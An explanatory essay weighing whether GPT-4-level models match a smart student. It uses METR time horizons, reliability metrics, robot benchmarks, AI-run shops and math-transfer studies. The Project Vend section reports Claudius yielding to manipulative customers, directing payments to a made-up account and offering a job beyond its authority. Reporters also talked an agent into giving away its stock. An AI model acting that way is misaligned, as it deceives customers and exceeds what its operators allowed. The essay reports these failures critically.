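METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

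### What 3.5 minutes does and doesn't mean

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon would not mean a model can do a professional's daily work. The people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and would be faster if they knew the project.

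The figure compares GPT-4 with professionals, not students. The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A student who has never programmed could not do many of these tasks at all, and one who has might need an hour for a task that takes a professional four minutes. GPT-4 may well have done better than most smart high-school students on METR's tasks.

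The horizon also exaggerates some kinds of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for models as the human time grows. It finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less added ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon lies in the lower range, so the rise from GPT-4 to o1 looks larger in minutes than it was in ability.

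According to METR, horizons also differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that the chart greatly overstates what agents can do in real research, where tasks are messier and success is harder to score automatically.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because there are more chances to go wrong. Suppose every step has to succeed and a mistake in one step doesn't affect the others. If each step has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of completing all *n* steps is *p*ⁿ.

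| Success per step | Over 20 steps | Over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the tasks it can finish half the time become ten times as long, but the same rise would hardly be visible on a benchmark of single questions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this their main argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, and they think it explains why progress can seem to slow on short tests while models finish much longer tasks.

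The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. If it is constant, a model's 50 per cent horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

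*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A model with a half-life of *h* succeeds half the time on tasks of length *h*, a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long, and an eighth of the time on tasks three times as long. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long. With a half-life of 3.5 minutes, GPT-4 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of just over a minute and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 3 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

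We can check this half-life against the two earlier tests, since their researchers also timed people.

| Test | People's average time | Predicted success for GPT-4 | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 1.8 minutes | 70% | 14% |
| GAIA, Level 1 | 6.8 minutes | 26% | 30% |
| GAIA, Level 2 | 10.5 minutes | 13% | 10% |
| GAIA, Level 3 | 17.7 minutes | 3% | 0% |

The predictions for GAIA are surprisingly good, given that its questions have little to do with programming and that people chose GPT-4's plugins. The prediction for WebArena is far too high: GPT-4's score of 14 per cent implies a half-life of only about 40 seconds. Clicking through a web page is quick for practised people, but it was hard for a model that had to read the page as a long list of numbered items. The time a task takes people can therefore be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model, and we shouldn't assume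 that GPT-4 could do any job that takes someone 3 minutes.

### When mistakes aren't final

The calculation with independent steps assumes that every mistake ruins the task, but people fix most of their mistakes. If an agent with 95 per cent success per step noticed and fixed four out of five of its errors, only 1 per cent of its steps would leave a lasting error. Its chance of completing 20 steps would rise from 36 to 82 per cent.

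GPT-4 could sometimes finish a task of many steps. To answer one GAIA question, it had to find the colour of the object that James Bond hides under at the end of *Goldfinger*. Its first web search, which used the word "object", didn't give the answer, so it searched for a parachute instead and found that it was orange and white. In WebArena, however, an agent typed the same search term over and over and did not succeed. Kwa and colleagues think that later models can complete longer tasks partly because they adapt better to their mistakes.

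Trying to fix mistakes can also introduce new ones. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that models sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one when a prompt tells them to reconsider. It therefore recommends that researchers count the correct answers a model spoils as well as the errors it repairs.

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, which breaks the assumption of independence in the other direction. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a long but simple task, so the models only had to carry it out. They made more errors once their input contained their own earlier errors. One possible reason is that language models learn to continue text in the same manner, and text full of mistakes usually goes on to contain more. Larger models had the same problem. Models that, unlike GPT-4, reason at length before answering had much less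 of it, and one of them, Qwen3, was still fairly accurate after a hundred turns.

### Does the risk of failure stay the same?

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant hazard rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes him as concluding that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". He and others had fitted a more flexible curve:

*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*)

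The number *s* sets the time scale, and *κ* (kappa) shows how the risk changes over time. If *κ* is 1, the risk is constant, as with a half-life. If *κ* is below 1, the risk falls over time. An analysis by Hamilton found a *κ* between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

This agrees with one of METR's original results. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons. A constant risk would make them only about three times shorter, while a *κ* of 0.7 would make them five times shorter.

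*Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that the overall risk of failure can fall after the first few steps even if the risk within each task stays the same. A falling overall risk therefore doesn't prove that agents get safer as they go, for instance because they have understood the task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10 per cent risk of failure in every ten minutes, and the other half are hard, with a 50 per cent risk. In the first ten minutes, 30 per cent of all runs fail. Most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so only 24 per cent of the remaining runs fail in the next ten minutes.

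METR's results suggest that tasks do differ this much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that completes half of the tasks every time could therefore have the same horizon as one that completes every task half the time. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at repeated runs of the same task.

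### Getting it right every time

A shop that uses an agent to handle returns wants it to deal correctly with every customer who has the same problem. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this. The agent works for an airline or an online shop and has to follow company rules and use the company's software while it talks to a customer played by another language model. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), typical failures include giving customers wrong information, breaking company rules and leaving a transaction unfinished.

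Yao and colleagues introduced pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, a GPT-4-level system, completed fewer than half of the tasks in a single attempt. On the shop tasks, its average chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25 per cent.

To estimate pass^*k*, researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes, and average this over the tasks:

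pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 runs out of 10. C(10, 8), the number of ways to choose eight runs from ten, is 45. Only one of those choices avoids both failures, so pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 per cent. *AgentWorld* takes this as the chance that the agent will satisfy eight users in a row, which is too pessimistic. If the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. The pass^8 formula is right on average over many tasks, but it can be far off for a single one.

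Most tests of agents that use computers report only single attempts, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) is an exception, with results for 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46 per cent of single attempts, but its estimated chance of getting a task right 20 times in a row (pass^20) was only 12 per cent. It actually completed 44 tasks, about 9 per cent, all 20 times; the estimate is higher because its formula gives some credit for less than perfect records. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58 per cent of single attempts, somewhat more than GPT-5.2, but its estimated pass^20 was 47 per cent, about four times as high.

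If Astra had had a 58 per cent chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would have been close to zero. Astra must have been nearly certain to succeed on some tasks and very likely to fail on others. Its failures are easier to work around than GPT-5.2's, because an employer can find out which tasks Astra handles and give it only those.

Kimi K3 had the opposite profile: it completed 94 per cent of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its estimated pass^20 was only 18 per cent. It could evidently do nearly all of them, but a user who saw only its best attempts would think it far more capable than it was in daily use.

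The best model can depend on whether the user can check its work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) had agents change unfamiliar software, with five attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks all five times on 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, and Astra on 36. Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice for someone who can test each attempt and keep the best, but Astra may be better for someone who has to rely on the first attempt. Both models earned full marks in only about a quarter of their attempts.

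## Could a language model do the jobs that students are hired for?

More than half of employed American teenagers work in restaurants, hotels and shops. In June and July 2026, accommodation and food services employed 32.2 per cent of working 16- to 19-year-olds and retail another 20.7 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Hospitality and retail sectors are still the largest sources of teen summer jobs*. A further 7.8 per cent worked in arts, entertainment and recreation, which includes many swimming pools and amusement parks. Marcus was therefore choosing typical student jobs when he said he would not hire GPT-4 as a lifeguard or to work in a restaurant or grocery store.

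Many students have no job. The share of teenagers in work peaked at 60.1 per cent in July 1978 and fell to 36.5 per cent by July 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Teens ages 16 to 19 were employed at nearly half the rate* (2026). Most of the fall happened long before language models. The Center for American Progress, a policy group in Washington, thinks AI is now starting to reduce the demand for cashiers by taking food orders. But food, accommodation and retail together employed 55.7 per cent of working teenagers in the summer of 2022, before GPT-4's release, and still 52.9 per cent in 2026.

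### The parts of a job in a grocery store

Suppose a sixteen-year-old refills the dairy shelves on a Saturday morning. The job sounds simple, but it has at least five parts.

| Part of the job | Example |
|---|---|
| Perceiving | Seeing that a carton at the back is leaking |
| Handling objects | Stacking yogurt without crushing it |
| Moving among people | Steering a loaded cart around a toddler |
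| Dealing with customers | Asking a few questions when someone wants "the cream my wife buys" |
| Noticing what needs doing | Mopping up a puddle that nobody has mentioned |

Handling objects and moving around need a body. Dealing with customers and noticing the puddle mostly need judgment. Perceiving needs a camera and the ability to understand what it shows.

Marcus said he would not hire GPT-4 even if it had a robot body, so his objection is mainly about judgment. But a model also can't stack yogurt without a body. Judgment and physical ability are therefore separate questions, and the evidence on each is quite different.

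### Why is stacking yogurt harder than calculus?

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or do well on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. GPT-4 is a good example, since it could pass AP calculus but not pick up a cup.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing, grasping and walking for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that we use them without thinking. Algebra is only a few thousand years old, and it feels difficult because our brains did not evolve for it, but it may take far less computation than catching a ball. On this view, people are poor judges of which tasks are hard because we don't notice the work our brains do unconsciously.

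One objection is that the age of a skill does not reliably predict how hard it is for a machine. Vision is very old, yet computers learned to recognise objects in photographs years before they could write a decent essay. Another is that the paradox may partly reflect which tasks people mention. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as remembering a short list, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's stock prices. These rarely come up because they surprise nobody. To test the paradox properly, someone would have to take a fair sample of tasks and compare how difficult they are for people and for computers.

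A simpler explanation for language models is their training data. People have put trillions of words on the internet, including many worked solutions to calculus problems, but they have recorded very little about how hard their fingers press on a yogurt cup. If missing data is the main reason, robots should improve quickly once companies collect enough recordings of movement. Moravec's explanation gives less reason to expect that. Both explanations could be true, and both imply that we can learn almost nothing from GPT-4's exam scores about its ability to stack a shelf.

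### Learning to drive

Kannegieter put driving first in his list of things that high-school students could do and models could not. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, often makes a similar point by saying that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

That figure is too low for most American teenagers. California requires drivers under 18 to complete 50 hours of supervised practice before the road test, ten of them at night, plus six hours with a professional instructor. Pennsylvania requires 65 hours, and Texas 30. Newly licensed teenagers crash much more often per mile than older drivers, so they are still learning when they get the licence.

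Even so, 50 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour is only 1,500 miles. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, first offered driverless taxi rides to the general public in 2020. By the middle of 2025, its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without anyone at the wheel, and it had simulated far more. Its cars also use laser sensors and detailed maps, and remote staff can advise them when they get stuck.

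The comparison between teenagers and Waymo's cars is not quite fair. A sixteen-year-old has spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, much of it while riding in cars, and none of this counts towards the 50 hours. Waymo drove most of its miles with paying passengers, so its total mileage does not show how much driving a car needs to become competent. Waymo can also train its software once and use it in thousands of cars, whereas each teenager has to learn separately. But a teenager still needs far less practice on the road, and that ability to pick up a new skill quickly is much of what an employer gets from a student.

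Driverless taxis run on systems that engineers built for driving, so they do not show that Kannegieter was wrong about GPT-4. He also mentioned leaked reports that cars from Cruise, a Waymo rival, needed human help every 2.5 to 5 miles. An essay that is 90 per cent right gets a good mark, but nobody, he added, would get into a car that was only 90 per cent accurate.

### What robots can do

Companies that build household robots often use a language model to make the plan and a second model to turn each step into movements of the arms and grippers. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) note in *Butter-Bench* that Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, uses a planning model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Leading chatbots are much larger, but a small model reacts faster. In the demonstrations companies gave in 2025, such as folding clothes and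 unloading dishwashers, the model that controlled the movements limited performance, so a cleverer planner would not have helped much.

A company's demonstration shows that a robot has done a task at least once. The company picks the room, the objects and the attempt it publishes, and viewers rarely learn how many attempts failed. But a shop needs a robot that can put away every crate, including torn ones.

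Independent tests have given much lower results. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 contest organised by researchers at Stanford, programs controlled a simulated two-armed robot doing 50 household chores. The organisers supplied 10,000 recorded demonstrations for training. The winning program scored about 26 per cent, including partial credit for unfinished chores. Robots have probably improved since then, and performance in a simulation may differ from performance in a real kitchen, but an employer would expect a student to complete far more of the work.

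### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in real businesses, designed Butter-Bench to test planning without the problem of movement. Sharrock and colleagues used a small wheeled robot built on the base of a robot vacuum cleaner, with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. The language model controlled it with simple commands, such as driving forward a given distance, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on a map, or sending someone a message. After each command, the model received new pictures and chose the next command.

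The job was to bring someone butter. Sharrock and colleagues tested the whole job and the five smaller tasks they divided it into, and each model tried every task five times. For comparison, three people who did not know the tasks or the building's layout beforehand steered the same robot through a web page, with the same commands and pictures as the models.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
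|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the models, 40 per cent, while the people averaged 95 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37 per cent, one fewer successful run out of 30, so the ranking of the top models means little. The gap between the models and the people is far too large to be luck, although only three people were tested.

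The people used the same robot, so the hardware can't explain the gap. Some failures came from poor perception and a poor sense of direction. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected that the butter was in a paper bag, turned to get a better view, turned back too far, and gave up because it was lost. Its 60 per cent for planning a route is less impressive than it looks, because the models tended to pick points in a straight line through the walls, and Sharrock and colleagues think Claude's robot sometimes drifted round the corner by accident.

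The failures with people are more relevant to Marcus's objection. When the robot arrived at the place marked on the map, the customer was not there. All three people asked where the customer had gone, but none of the six models did in any of their 30 runs. In another task, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove off six seconds later with the butter still on its tray, because the robot had no arms to unload it. One of the three people also failed the waiting task, so it may not have been obvious that the robot had to wait. But a student who found the customer missing would almost certainly ask someone.

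Sharrock and colleagues also tested a Gemini model that Google had trained specially for robots. It scored 27 per cent, below the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they concluded that this training did not seem to help. This is weak evidence, because the robot model responded about as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, and may have been built on it.

GPT-4 was not in the test. The tested models came out at least two years later and were mostly much stronger, so GPT-4 would probably have done no better. Newer models have since replaced all of them and may well score higher.

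### A shop without a shopkeeper

Running a shop can test a model's judgment without a robot, because people can carry the goods. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers by text message, and Andon Labs staff filled the fridge.

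Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. It also refused requests for harmful substances. But it lost money, mostly through mistakes that a person could avoid without business training. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

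Claudius also gave in easily to customers. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that the discounts would end, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic wrote that if it were going into the vending business, "we would not hire Claudius". Marcus had said much the same about GPT-4, but Anthropic was judging its own model, which was two years newer.

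Claudius planned poorly, setting prices without first checking costs, and was gullible, giving in to customers who asked nicely. These failures did not come from hardware or perception. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too eager to please.

Anthropic did not have a person run the same shop for comparison, so we don't know how a student would have done. A sixteen-year-old would probably have noticed the free Coke, but might have set some bad prices too. The customers were also unusually difficult, since many worked on AI and immediately tried to make the shopkeeper misbehave, which few teenagers at a checkout face.

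For the second phase, Anthropic used newer versions of Claude and gave Claudius better tools. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thinks the fixed procedures, which resemble the checklists shops give new employees, were among the most useful changes.

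Anthropic also added a second agent as Claudius's boss, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the boss approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The boss ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

Some of the improvement may have come from the customers, since Anthropic admits its staff had grown tired of asking for discounts. They could still fool Claudius in other ways. When someone reported shoplifting, it offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. It also agreed to a contract that would have fixed the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. A student would not have known about that law either, but would not have been negotiating such contracts.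 Wall Street Journal reporters who tried the system in their newsroom talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Models as bosses

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full-sized shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna had $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, designed the logo and hired two employees, but it failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). People at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits.

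After five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget was left and the shop had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). These figures are weaker evidence about Luna's judgment than they seem. Luna did not choose the premises, and Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If Andon Labs takes the rent out of the budget, it accounts for most of the drop. The founders also had not expected the shop to make money.

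Luna's individual decisions are better evidence. It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had to be reminded of its own rules before it dismissed the employee. Andon Labs staff prompted it to search its memory and consider whether the employee was still suitable, then reviewed its decision before carrying it out.

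A stronger model did not fix this. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Some human managers are this lenient too, and the employees seem to have liked it, but a manager who chose to be lenient would have remembered the policy.

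Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, with an agent called Mona that first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona handled the paperwork well. It read the lease, listed tasks in order of urgency, hired two baristas, and charged one customer $952 for 300 coffees to give away, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes. It did worse with the kitchen. In the first week, it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

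The mistake with the eggs suggests that Mona did not combine its information about eggs with its information about the kitchen. The other mistakes look more like memory failures. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered too much bread or none. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that when an old order dropped out of the window, Mona no longer had any record of it. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000, some of it on setting up.

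Andon Labs later switched Mona to GPT-5.5, and it began to check the stock down to the box and ask why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. But when a reporter asked for a cinnamon bun, the shop had none because Mona had not ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable (Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026)). That was only one visit, but it suggests that closer checking had not yet solved the ordering problem.

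In both businesses, the model works as the manager and people do the jobs that students usually get. At Andon Market, they greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026), and in Stockholm they make the coffee. Few sixteen-year-olds could negotiate a lease or recruit staff, so in some ways these agents do harder work than Marcus had in mind. But an employer still has to hire a person to fill the fridge.

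### Taking orders at the drive-through

Taking drive-through orders requires only hearing, speech and a connection to the till, not hands. Many students do this job, so it is a fairer test of a model than running a café.

McDonald's tested an automated system from IBM at more than 100 American restaurants and ended the trial in the summer of 2024. Customers had posted videos of the system adding bacon to ice cream and far more chicken nuggets than they wanted to their orders. McDonald's said it still expected to use voice ordering in future. The trial began in 2021, well before GPT-4, so its failure is weak evidence about GPT-4-level systems. Mishearing someone over engine noise is a failure of perception, but a student who thought they had heard an order for bacon on ice cream would normally check.

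Taco Bell kept its system but became more cautious. By August 2025 it had automated ordering at more than 500 drive-throughs. One customer had ordered 18,000 cups of water, apparently to get the system to hand over to a person. The chain said it was reconsidering where to use the technology and that people might do better at very busy restaurants. A limit on order size would stop that trick, but someone has to anticipate each trick, whereas a new employee would recognise the order as a joke without being given a rule. Wendy's was more confident and planned to have its own system in at least 500 restaurants by the end of 2025.

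Presto, which sold automated ordering to several burger chains, disclosed in 2023 that remote workers, some in the Philippines, helped with more than 70 per cent of orders. A chain's decision to keep such a system therefore does not prove that the model does the job alone. To compare a system with a student, we would need to know how many orders each gets right without help, and the chains have published little about this.

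### But GPT-4 was only a chatbot

An obvious reply is that nobody claimed GPT-4 had a body, so it makes no sense to mark a chatbot down for being unable to rescue swimmers.

The reply works for the claim that GPT-4 outscored most students on tests, which require no physical work, and for Aschenbrenner's forecast about remote workers. It does not work for the claim that GPT-4 could do what a smart student can do, which includes stacking shelves. Limiting that claim to desk work would exclude most of the jobs in Pew's figures, and the shops would still be evidence against it. Claudius and Mona set prices and ordered stock entirely through a computer, while people did all the physical work. Both ran on models newer than GPT-4, yet they made mistakes that a sensible student would probably have avoided.

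The lack of a body does not fully explain why GPT-4 could not do these jobs. If a body were all it lacked, a model that was given one should have been able to use it. Butter-Bench gave models stronger than GPT-4 a body they could steer by typing, and the best completed only two-fifths of the runs.

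## Why do models do worse when a familiar question changes?

A model's failure at running a shop is hard to explain because the job involves so many things at once. School math problems are easier to study because researchers can take a problem that a model solves, change one detail, and see whether the model still gets the answer. Experiments like this measure transfer, which is how well success on one set of tasks carries over to another.

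### Three ways to get the right answer

GSM8k is a popular benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one of them, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, or 624.

A model could recall the answer 624 if the problem and its answer were in its training data. It could also interpolate between similar examples, since many school problems describe something weekly and ask about a year, and multiplying all the numbers together and then by 52 usually works. Or it could apply a method, working out what each number stands for and what the question asks. We can find out which of these happened by testing the model on changed versions of the problem, but not from the original alone.

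| Version of the problem | Right answer | Recall | Interpolation | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 624 | right | right | right |
| The letters have 5 pages | 1,040 | wrong | right | right |
| The letters have 3 pages, but the year has 40 weeks | 480 | wrong | probably wrong | right |

A single wrong answer proves little because anyone can make a mistake, so researchers need to test many such problems. The distinction between interpolating and applying a method is also unclear, because people learn methods from examples too.

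### New problems of the same kind

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models were recalling GSM8k problems. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. They paid people to write new problems in the style of GSM8k without help from a language model. A second person solved each problem, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. The new test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of the 2,108 drafted problems.

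The comparison is only fair if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem in a set of five and succeeded 22 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new ones may be slightly easier.

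| Model | Old problems | New problems | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop of the models tested. GPT-4 had none, so it was not just reproducing memorized answers to arithmetic problems, as it seems to have done with old programming contests. Even the models with the largest drops solved many problems they could not have seen.

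Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the old questions, which should be higher if the model was trained on them. This likelihood had only a moderate correlation, 0.36, with the size of the drop. The Llemma models were likely to generate the old questions, yet their scores hardly dropped, while Math-Shepherd lost 7 points without being especially likely to generate them.

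Strong models may also do well on new problems even when the old ones have leaked. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of a drop. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the company is unlikely to have kept the test out of the training data for that model alone.

### The five small kiwis

A model that interpolates can also pass GSM1k, because the new problems resemble the old ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, made larger changes in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with an extra clause that didn't affect the answer.

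In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. The changed version adds that "five of them were a bit smaller than average", referring to Sunday's kiwis. The answer is still 190, because size doesn't affect the count. But OpenAI's o1-mini and the much weaker Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

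The extra conditions change the answer. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. If the rate then falls to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the call costs $24. If there is also a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10, it costs $18.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One more condition | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
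|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 63% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88% | 81% | 63% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 94% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 95% | 94% | 77% |

Changing the names and numbers in a question did not affect GPT-4o's score. Adding two conditions lowered its score by 7 points, and adding an irrelevant clause lowered it by 32. The newer o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, lost 2 and 19 points on the same changes. Long reasoning therefore nearly eliminated the drop from extra conditions, but much of the drop from irrelevant clauses remained.

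Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models match each problem to solutions in their training data, where a phrase about some of the fruit usually calls for a subtraction. To check this, they put eight worked versions of the same problem in the prompt, with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause, so a model only had to copy the method. This hardly helped several models, although some weaker ones did much better. This is good evidence that the models that barely improved were following a familiar pattern, because they were shown the right method and still used the extra number.

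The researchers' broader conclusion, that the models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning, is too strong. A model that ignores an irrelevant clause 77 per cent of the time has some ability to tell which information matters, and a model that could only match patterns should have had much more trouble with two new conditions.

### Were the new questions harder?

Some of the drops may come from the particular questions used rather than from the models. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected that Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact. A model that solves 90 per cent of such problems in the long run could easily score from 84 to 96 on a particular hundred. Mirzadeh and colleagues later added to their paper that, on these critics' assumptions, the drops from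 new names and numbers are not statistically significant.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the originals than was typical for the new versions. But every model took the same 100 problems, so nearly all of them would drop together if those problems happened to be a little easier than their variants. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* describes a retest of 20 models with a method that allows for differences in difficulty between questions. The retest found that the drops were often statistically weak and came partly from biases in the new dataset. Mirzadeh and colleagues counted more three-digit answers in the new problems than in the originals, although they also found that two of the models could add four-digit numbers almost perfectly.

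Their results table also seems to contain copying mistakes. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version differ by 13 points on the original problems but have identical scores on four of the five new sets.

None of this can explain why adding an irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points, but unclear wording may explain part of it. One problem gives the prices of 10 loaves and 10 muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" suggests that the donation matters, so a careful student might have made the same mistake.

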